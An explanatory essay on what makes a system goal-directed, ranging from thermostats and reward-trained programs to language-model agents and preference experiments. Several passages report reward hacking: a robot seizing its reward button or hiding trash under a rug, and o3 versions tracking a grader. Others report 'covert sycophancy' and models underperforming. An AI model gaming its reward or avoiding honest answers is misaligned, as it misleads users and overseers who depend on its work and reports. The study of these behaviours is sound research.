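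## Can a system act with no goal inside it, and what makes a goal real?

A shopper who doesn't care which can of soup they take still has the goal of getting soup. Simpler systems act without consulting a goal. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on when its sensor reads below 20°C and off when it reads above. The setting on the dial is only a little like a goal, because if the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps switching it on, while a person who wanted a warm room would try something else, such as lighting a fire.

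In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots out of layers of simple reactions to their sensors, with no central map or plan. He argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep looking at it instead of storing a description. A robot that always keeps its right hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls are all connected, without a map or a description of the exit.

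The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses a comparison from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah between two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works through every continuation and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a giant table. Only the first seems to be driven by a goal, even though both make the same moves.

The difference appears if the rules change so that three in a row loses. A programmer only has to change that one rule in the first program, but the table will keep making three in a row, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

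### How a score can shape a system and then disappear

Training can produce the same kind of policy, so nobody has to write such a table by hand. For example, a program might choose between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. It has one adjustable number, θ, and pulls the left lever with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At the start θ is 0, so the program pulls each lever half the time.

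After each pull, a training algorithm multiplies the reward by the probability that the program would have pulled the other lever. It adds the result to θ after a left pull and subtracts it after a right pull. The first left pull gives a reward of 1, so θ rises by 0.5 and the chance of pulling left becomes 62%. Two more left pulls raise that chance to 71% and then 76%. Right pulls give no reward, so they leave θ unchanged. Eventually the program almost always pulls left.

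The reward is in the training algorithm's formula, but the finished program has only θ. It stores no value for either lever and receives no information about rewards. If someone switches off the training and then swaps the levers, the program will keep pulling left and get no reward.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) that something similar holds for much more capable systems. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. Later the robot works out that the button causes the reward. Turner questioned the common expectation that it would then seize the button, because its training has strengthened dealing with trash and it has never acted for the sake of reward. If it does care about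 clearing up trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually turn the robot into one that cares about buttons.

Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a target, and the target is the only red object around, then training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, and it produced people who care about things like friends and food.

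Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that once a system understands its situation well, a policy of doing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to get more reward than a policy of completing the task. If the trainer sometimes presses the button for trash that is only hidden under a rug, a robot that predicts button presses will earn more than one that cleans. Steven Byrnes answered that an agent may never try the actions on which the two policies differ, and that an intelligent agent that already cares about the task may avoid them on purpose. Christiano doubted that this would be enough unless the reward matched the task almost perfectly in practice.

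Byrnes also preferred a weaker claim than Turner's, namely that trained agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. The lever program is enough to prove this weaker claim. How often capable systems end up like that program is an empirical question, and it depends on what they learn as well as on the training method.

A reply in the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* uses the same two levers to make this point. Developers train a second network by the same method, but give it a memory and its past rewards as an input. They then stop training it and swap the levers. The network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times without reward, then abruptly switches to the other. Training has produced a policy that follows the reward, even though the training method contains no model of levers or swaps.

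The reply describes this network as optimising the reward, but also notes that the network could be replaced by a one-line rule that repeats the last choice if the recent rewards add up to enough and otherwise switches. That rule follows the reward without giving either lever a value, so a system can track a score without scoring its options.

Language models are a harder case because they have read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Turner writes in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* that he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 followed their beliefs about a grader's preferences more closely as reinforcement learning went on.

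### What an agent with many goals must know

Brooks's robots worked without a world model, but each did only a few things. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve many different goals must have one.

They consider an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The simplest goal is to reach some state, either at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence, as in "first A, then B", or as alternatives. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

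A *goal-conditioned agent* is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is fairly competent. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible policy's. If the best possible policy succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1 succeeds at least 72% of the time.

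You can then work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes, but you don't know this. You ask the agent to press either a red or a blue button and then push the door 100 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier result. If you repeat this with *k* running from 0 to 99, the agent will switch from blue to red when *k* is about 30, which tells you that the door opens on about 30% of pushes.

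With only ten pushes, the estimate would be much rougher, which is why deeper goals reveal more. A less competent agent also blurs the estimate, because it may press either button when the two results are almost equally likely. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of a probability *P* is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

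| Goal depth *n* | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Depth matters far more here than reliability. An agent that can handle very long goals must have an accurate model, even if its success rate falls well short of the best possible. However, the model may be inaccurate about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the estimate from an agent with a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10% could be off by 0.015, which is more than the probability itself.

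Richens and colleagues prove that at depth one, where an agent looks only one step ahead, even a perfect agent's choices reveal no useful limits on any of the probabilities. If the agent presses the left button to open a door at the next step, this shows at most that the left button is at least as likely to open it as the right. The agent would make the same choice if the chances were 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%.

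They also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption of competence. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't see everything. But if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy doesn't depend on the probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it.

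"Contain" has a weak sense in this theorem. A huge table with an action for every history and every goal would meet the definition of an agent, and the probabilities could be recovered from it in the same way, though nothing in it makes predictions. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Their result is still stronger than the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby summed up by saying that every good regulator of a system is a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that, under the 1970 theorem, a policy of doing the same thing in every state could count as a model.

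The new theorem doesn't show that agents need goals, because it assumes that someone gives the agent one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that in this and similar theorems the task is a known input, and researchers work out the agent's model by varying that task. A taxi that can reach any address must have something equivalent to a map. The converse doesn't hold, as the endgame table shows.

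### Every behaviour maximises something

Researchers can also work backwards and infer a goal from what a system does, but this is too easy. They can define a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the system does after each possible history and 0 to anything else. Any system, whether a chess champion or a vacuum cleaner, maximises the function defined for it in this way.

Shah used this construction in 2018 against the argument that advanced AI would pursue goals in the world, and gather resources to achieve them, because it would maximise expected utility. He replied that a robot that does nothing but twitch also maximises expected utility. He contrasted it with a robot whose goal is to twitch as much as possible, which, unlike the first, has a reason to protect its power supply.

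One way to rule out Shah's function is to let utility depend only on results, not on the actions that led to them. But Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, mention another trivial function, which gives every outcome a value of 0. Any behaviour maximises it, since no alternative does better. A useful test therefore also has to exclude functions that value every outcome equally.

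Some of Shah's critics said he had missed the point, because developers train AI systems by grading results, and such training would eliminate a preference for one exact sequence of twitches. Shah could accept this, since he had claimed only that the mathematics is not enough without facts about how people build AI. Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed his essay, agreed with him about the mathematics but thought the argument's defenders had meant that if an agent does have goals, expected utility is the right way to model it.

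### Looking consistent and being consistent

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objected that Shah's construction looks only at behaviour. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. If the program was acting on a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weighed them differently each time, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

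Grace's other example is a pair of parked cars. The couple in the first car are happy to sit there. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car moves, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle the argument. Grace thinks that systems with conflicting preferences will usually become more goal-directed as they become more consistent.

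Grace's disagreement with Shah turned out to be small. In the comments on *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Shah accepted that a system with weak or conflicting goals has some reason to develop stronger ones. He had meant to question the earlier step from being intelligent to having any goals at all. Grace agreed that the tendency she described probably doesn't affect a system with no goals.

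Richard Ngo raised a harder problem in the same discussion. Grace's reply depends on preferences inside the system that are separate from its behaviour, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what these are. Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, and a points system might help doctors decide whom to treat first. But nobody could design an artificial liver by trying to maximise its health points. Ngo thought that talk of utility similarly hides how little we know about how goals work in a real mind or machine.

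### Does the goal help you predict?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. In the *physical stance*, you work it out from the system's physical make-up. In the *design stance*, you assume the system will work as its designer intended. In the *intentional stance*, you assume it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. Dennett thought we should treat something as an agent when the intentional stance is useful for understanding it, a test that doesn't require looking inside.

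Assuming that a strong chess program wants to win is very useful for predicting its moves. You could in principle calculate the next move from the program's code, but it is much quicker to ask which move would help it win. For a thermostat, the rule "on below 20°C, off above" is as short as any description of what the thermostat wants, and predicts its behavior just as well.

Ronny Fernandez used this idea to answer Shah. Suppose you have to write a program that predicts the twitching robot. One version prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the effects of every possible movement, and selects the movement that scores 1 on Shah's utility function. The second program is far longer and predicts no better. The robot does maximise that function, but the function doesn't help anyone predict the robot, because you have to know what the robot will do before you can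 write the function.

Shah replied that this makes goals depend on the observer's ignorance. Many people with no technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that they are trying to do something, but we shouldn't worry that laptops will take over the world. Fernandez had partly anticipated this objection by proposing the length of the shortest predictive program as a measure. That length doesn't depend on what a particular person knows, though it varies somewhat with the programming language.

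In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues developed a way to measure a system's goal-directedness by how much better you can predict its choices if you assume it is pursuing a particular utility function. If a chess program has 32 legal moves, a random guess gives the one it plays a probability of 1/32. If assuming that the program wants to win raises this to 1/2, the assumption adds four bits. A thermostat also scores well, since you can predict its behaviour much better than chance by assuming that it "wants" 20°C. Fernandez's comparison is stricter because it compares the goal-based explanation with the best explanation that doesn't involve a goal.

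As long as the rules stay the same, we can't tell the two noughts-and-crosses programs apart by prediction. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) object more generally in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* that predicting a system's behaviour from the intentional stance doesn't identify what causes it.

### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents* (2023), Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a test that separates the two programs. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the program that searches through continuations changes its moves and the table doesn't. The twitching robot also fails the test, because it would twitch whatever effect twitching had. Experiments on rats that no longer want their food rely on a similar idea, but they change the value of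 the outcome rather than what the action causes.

The lever programs show that the result can depend on what you count as part of the system. The program with a single number fails the test on its own, because it keeps pulling left after the swap. If its training algorithm is still running, the two together pass, though slowly, because the program has to pull the right lever by chance before a reward can change θ. The network with a memory passes alone. A handwritten table fails, but the table and its author together pass, because the author would have written different entries for a different game. So the training objective can explain how a system came to act as it does, or it can go on correcting the system now.

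Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for a sign of agency in how a system processes information. They distinguish three classes:

- Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems may also depend on past inputs, but always process them by the same rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own earlier outputs.

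They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but that not all of them are. As a demonstration, they simulated a thermostat and two versions of a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. Under a steadily repeating signal, the thermostat responds the same way each time. The ordinary memristor responds with a delay that depends on what came before, but it settles into a fixed pattern. The other memristor also adjusts its own sensitivity, so its pattern slowly drifts.

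This hierarchy measures adaptation more than goals. The third device adjusts itself toward target values that its designers fixed, so it hardly has more of a goal than a thermostat does. A chess program that searches for a win by an unchanging method seems to fail the condition, although it is one of the clearest cases of a system selecting actions to bring about a result. The classes can also be hard to apply. Kagan and colleagues list the classical on/off thermostat as an example of Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat, which also just switches between fully on and fully off, as an example of Class II.

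### Does agency depend on who is looking?

Abel and colleagues conclude that no test can avoid such choices. They start from four conditions a system must meet to be an agent, mostly from the work of Xabier Barandiaran and others, and argue that each depends on a "reference frame", a set of decisions the observer has to make first.

- **It has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of them or part of the world. Similarly, an engineer can count a whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers.
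- **It is the source of its own actions.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't act, while a bird that flaps its wings does. Kenton and colleagues' method can tell such cases apart, but they acknowledge that its result depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model.
- **It has a goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. The observer needs some principle, such as Dennett's, for deciding which of these goals are meaningful.
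- **It adapts its behaviour to pursue the goal.** A policy that gives different actions for different inputs may seem adaptive. But it also always gives the same action for the same input, so one can equally call it fixed.

Abel and colleagues call these decisions arbitrary. Kagan and colleagues object that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system.

The comparison with physics suggests this is too pessimistic. A passenger sitting in a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. The passenger's speed depends on the frame you choose, but it has a definite value in each frame. Similarly, whether the lever program adapts depends on whether you count the training algorithm as part of it, but there is a definite answer either way.

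However, the comparison has a weakness. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues admit they have no precise definition of a frame and no settled principle for choosing one. They suggest choosing the frame that predicts or explains best. That would make the choice less arbitrary, but two frames might do equally well or suit different purposes.

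Much of what people want to know about an agent doesn't depend on whether we describe it as having goals. Two engineers can disagree about whether a cleaning robot really has the goal of a tidy room and still agree on what it will do if someone hides the trash under a rug, shows it the reward button or cuts off its power. They can test those predictions by trying each one.

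## Are language models stores of knowledge or agents?

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a passage. ChatGPT and coding agents such as Claude Code contain language models. Some researchers regard a language model as a store of other people's knowledge, like a library. Others think it is an agent with beliefs and desires of its own.

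### Libraries and librarians

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models with writing, printing and libraries, which let people use what others have learned. In 2025 she, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* that large models are a new kind of cultural and social technology, and that it is a mistake to view them mainly as intelligent agents. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a job application, for example, draws on hundreds or thousands of applications that other people wrote.

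In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs*, Shalizi (2025) is blunter than the joint paper and denies that language models have goals even in the sense that a thermostat does. He says that a model told to be an agent only produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He allows one exception, half in jest. If a model ran forever, its output would gradually stop depending on the prompt, so one could say that its goal is to forget the prompt, but only in the sense that a rock's goal is to roll downhill.

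*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) first defends the view that language models are like libraries against the objection that libraries contain only what people have written, whereas language models produce new sentences. If the wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make it, because the word comes from an author who did mean him. Similarly, a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its records might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it has a meaning, because the name comes from earlier human uses and the program preserves the structure of a human sentence. A language model does something similar on a much larger scale. It produces intelligible text because its training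 text was intelligible, and it would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

New names are harder to explain than inherited ones. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a new name for a real historical figure and give some facts about that person. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no author in the training text had used it for him, so it can't have inherited its reference. On a standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to someone. If GPT-4 has no intentions, the intention behind "Marion Starlight" must have come from someone else.

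Lederman and Mahowald think that neither the user who wrote the prompt nor the reader explains why the name refers to Robespierre. In their view, it would still refer to him if a random text generator had produced the same prompt by chance. And if a reader's understanding were enough, a frog that croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rain would be speaking English. They conclude that the Robespierre example is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for philosophers who ascribe these states wherever doing so explains behaviour well.

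They also have some sympathy with a simpler reply, that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody. This reply raises little difficulty for the library view, because a reader can still see that the description fits Robespierre, just as they could if a database had printed the same facts without a name. And if the model did intend to name Robespierre, it was doing what the user had asked, so the intention would not show that it wants anything apart from what users request.

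### More evidence of belief than of desire

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) find strong evidence that language models represent the world and weaker evidence that they have desires. One of their main examples is a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or a description of the board. Li's team then trained a second program to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. In another test, they left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The model did equally well in those games, so it had not simply memorised games it had seen.

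The Othello model keeps track of the board, but that doesn't mean it wants to win. To have desires, a system must be disposed to act in ways that would bring about what it wants. Coding agents come closest. They divide a job into steps, write code, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set these agents' goals, and that the agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Their behaviour also depends on a mix of influences from training and instructions, with no clear order of priority.

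They think instability may be the most serious problem, because a slight change in a question can make a model behave very differently. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent. The one playing chess with you would have the goal of winning and no interest in poetry. Another is that all the different answers serve a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user. If so, a model's answers should depend on what the user seems to want and not on irrelevant details, such as which of two options comes first.

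In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) argues that models have a great many beliefs but only one desire. He asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac. It replied that Balzac married in Berdychiv, that his bride was there too, that he was not in Rome that day, and that a fan who wants to see where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks you could predict these answers only by ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv.

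However, he sees no reason to think that ChatGPT wants to inform anyone or to help Sally. People have such desires because they are social creatures who need one another's cooperation, and a language model has no needs. He compares ChatGPT to a chess computer, whose moves make sense if we assume only that it wants to play chess. Similarly, he says, a chatbot wants only to play the "chat game", which consists of giving replies that are cooperative by human standards. He calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" ("conative" means to do with wanting).

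Frankish's view that a language model has a single desire, to play a conversational game, suits a chatbot better than a coding agent. Frankish says we need to ascribe more desires to people because what they say is connected with so much else they do. A coding agent also does more than talk, since it edits files until the tests pass. Frankish could extend the game to include files and tests, but then wanting to play would include wanting this particular program to work, and the single desire would contain a new goal for every task.

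### From text predictor to agent

People who disagree about whether language models are agents are often talking about different systems. Shalizi mainly describes a program that has learned the patterns in a body of text. A coding agent contains such a program, which developers have trained further and connected to tools.

Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, adjusting the numbers inside it so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. The result is a *base model*. After "The cat sat on the", it gives some probability to "mat" and some to "banana". A separate piece of code, not the model, draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

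A language model is trained to predict text accurately, but after training it no longer receives any measure of how well it predicts. Any goals its output expresses belong to the authors and characters it imitates. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this idea with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by one author, without labels identifying the authors.

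Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author and 33% with the second. The other 36% mixed the two sets of beliefs. A simple program could identify which kind of author had written an article with 98% accuracy, using the network's internal state after five statements. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of the network's output expressed that author's beliefs. The network as a whole has no consistent view, because one article it generates can contradict the last.

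Real authors also have purposes, and a model can learn these too. Andreas describes a network that researchers at OpenAI trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units indicated whether a reviewer was praising or criticising the product, and the researchers could make the network write praise or criticism by fixing that unit's value. A base model can continue a rave review or a complaint, just as the endgame table shows how to win, draw or lose. The model is more likely to produce one than the other only when the prompt makes that kind of author more likely.

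If you ask a base model a question, it may respond with more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further, using ratings of its answers from people or other AI systems. A training algorithm makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely, and in a common version, a penalty also keeps the model close to the base model. In the simplest case, the ideal new probability of each answer is its old probability multiplied by *e* raised to the power of its rating, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If a base model gives probabilities of 0.2 to a helpful answer, 0.5 to a vague one and 0.3 to a rude one, and their ratings are 2, 1 and 0, the new probabilities are 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10.

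The developers express their goal through the ratings, but the finished model does not look these up when it answers. Training has given it a stronger tendency to be helpful. Someone with both the original and the trained model could work out the differences between the ratings by comparing the probabilities the two models assign to the same answers, so an observer can ascribe a score to the trained model. Only experiments can settle whether the model also represents anything like that score.

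The third component is a program around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a *harness*, the code that prepares its prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of progress. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model produces a command to open a file. The harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the text and calls the model again. This continues until the model produces a message that the job is done or the harness reaches a limit.

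Recent definitions differ on whether the goal is part of the agent. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, say the goal shapes a particular run but isn't a component of the agent. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, allows goals from outside or inside, but requires an agent to plan over several steps, keep track of its surroundings and have a lasting effect on them. By this standard, neither a basic chatbot nor the two-square vacuum cleaner is an agent. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls a model alone a "stateless" engine without goals, and says "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal".

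These definitions are compatible if stating a goal is different from pursuing it. Adding "repair the failing test" to a coding agent's prompt changes what the agent does next, whereas writing a goal into the endgame table has no effect. The user's goal is in the prompt, but it affects what the agent does only because the further training has made the model likely to follow instructions and the harness runs a loop that turns the model's text into actions. If the user asks for something else, the same model and harness will pursue that instead.

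This also answers Shalizi's remark about prompting a model to be an agent. Even if the model is only producing the text that an agent would produce, that text can be a command to delete a file, and the file is deleted when the harness runs it.

### What models choose when they have to do the work

A model that takes its goals from users might still favour some tasks over others. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model pairs of tasks and had it choose one from each pair and start on it. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose, and take no position on whether the models feel anything.

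One experiment offered language models a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. With output length held equal, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models. This result is surprising because developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

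In another experiment, each model chose one question from each of 900 pairs. The pairs drew on 200 questions, 180 of them real ones from Quora. Wang and colleagues made the other 20 by letting models write freely and then composing questions that would prompt similar writing. These "leisure" questions ranked highest with nearly every model. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low with all 20 models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions scored 310 points lower on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, so a model would choose one over an otherwise similar question only about 14% of the time.

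Wang and colleagues call this avoidance "covert sycophancy", because a model that avoids the question never has to say anything unwelcome. But the models labelled the questions themselves and agreed only moderately on the labels. The result for leisure questions also has a simpler explanation. Models tend to write a certain kind of text when left alone, so they may choose questions that call for it simply because that text is already likely. Wang and colleagues did not test base models, so they can't tell which stage of training produced any of these preferences.

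They also found that more capable models had fewer cyclic preferences like those of the professor with three contracts. For the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. Part of this may come from weaker models ignoring the questions. If a model always picks the first option and the order is random, a quarter of all sets of three will form a cycle, the same as if it chose at random. Without the models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for a similar experiment with tasks from various jobs, where it could easily be chance.

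Wang and colleagues count every cycle as incoherent, whatever causes it. But a model that always takes the first option has shown no preference about the questions, so its cycles don't reflect conflicting preferences.

### Do the choices depend on the wording?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had already found that more capable models have more coherent preferences. They asked models to choose between descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, but the choices had no consequences for the models. They then fitted a utility function to the choices. It gives each outcome an average utility and some random variation, so a model usually, but not always, picks the outcome with the higher average. If both utilities have a standard deviation of 1, the model picks that outcome 76% of the time when the averages differ by 1, and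 92% of the time when they differ by 2.

The fitted numbers also give exchange rates, such as how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues found that models valued people of some nationalities above others, a preference their developers presumably had not intended.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell objected in 2025 that such choices shift with the wording of the question. Later work supports this objection. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test of 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term options. For time spans of one to five years, several model families often changed their answer when the two options swapped places. Changing the description of the situation moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points but hardly affected others. *LLMs Contain Multitudes*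 (2026) reports that models' rankings of countries change with the setting in which they are deployed.

Answers that change with the setting are weaker evidence against a model having real preferences than answers that change with the order of the options. People may rank candidates differently as employers and as friends, and still have real preferences in both roles. But the order of the options has nothing to do with what anyone wants, including the user. Reversals caused by reordering therefore also count against the idea that a model's answers are unstable because it has a stable goal of pleasing the user.

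A strong habit of choosing the first option can hide a weak preference. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options and estimated the effect of position separately, so they could detect such a preference across many choices, even if it might make no difference to any single one.

### Ranking a prize without working for it

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models try harder for outcomes they prefer, as people usually do. They first repeated Mazeika's method with seven models and four kinds of outcome, such as saving people of a given nationality or adopting a policy. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

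They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition and said that a sponsor would bring about some outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other models judged which piece was better without knowing what the prize was. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt.

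| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the resulting work |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize in place of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added plea to do the task very well | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer" in place of "a skilled writer" | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize in place of no prize | 40.5% |

Offering language models a prize they preferred made no clear difference to the quality of their essays in 8,400 comparisons. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better essays than no prize. Letting the models reason before writing did not help either. They could write better essays, since a direct plea improved their work.

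Similarly, the patients who had lost self-activation squeezed the handgrip properly on instruction but no harder for more money. The cause may be quite different in a language model, which might treat the sponsor as part of a story. A person who didn't believe the prize was real wouldn't work for it either. The models did respond to harmful prizes, though perhaps only because developers had trained them not to assist with harm.

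A ranking might also affect what a model chooses without affecting how hard it tries. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

Language models may not make full use of their knowledge and skills, even for a goal that the user states directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues tested this in 2025 with models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They measured how well each model did the parts of a task, such as gathering information and carrying out a plan, then used the results to estimate how well it could do the whole task. For example, a model might be able to take careful measurements when asked, but take too few when they are only a step toward another goal. Most models did worse on the whole task than estimated, and encouragement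 in the prompt had only a moderate effect.

### Having a preference and reporting one

Consistent answers aren't enough to show that a model has preferences, because it could answer just as consistently in the role of a fictional miser. Andreas's network wrote articles that agreed with one author's beliefs without holding those beliefs itself. Predicting a model's answers accurately shows that they follow a pattern, but not whether the pattern belongs to the model or to a character that the questions prompt it to play.

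If the preference is the model's own, it should survive changes that don't matter to it, such as the order of the options or a new set of labels. It should also affect what the model does, not just how it answers questions about preferences. Researchers could give a coding agent two jobs, one of which it usually chooses, and then make that job harder to reach. An agent that prefers the job should sometimes take extra steps to get it, and should find another route if the first one is blocked. If it merely reports a preference, it may name the job when asked and then start on whichever one is easier to reach. Wang and colleagues' experiments partly test this, because each choice determined what the model did next, but the model didn't have to take extra steps to get either task.

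Researchers can also look inside a model, which is much harder to do with a person. They might find activity that matches its ranking of outcomes and alter it, as OpenAI's researchers did with the unit that tracked praise and criticism. If the model then ranks the outcomes differently and also chooses different jobs, the activity guides what it does. If only its answers to the questionnaire change, the activity is what it uses to report a preference.

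## Can a machine be built that knows and never chooses?

If a developer removes a coding agent's tools and harness, it can no longer edit files and can only answer questions. Some researchers have hoped to make very capable AI safe by building only systems that answer questions. Such a system would be like a chess endgame table for medicine, engineering and every other field, and people would decide what to do with its answers.

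### Google Maps as a model

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a "tool" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) and compared it to Google Maps. The program scores routes on factors such as distance and traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car along the best route. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate calculating from acting, and that a tool would have no reason to trick its users.

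A system can score actions without carrying out any of them. Google Maps, for example, uses a scoring function whenever someone asks for a route, but it doesn't drive the car.

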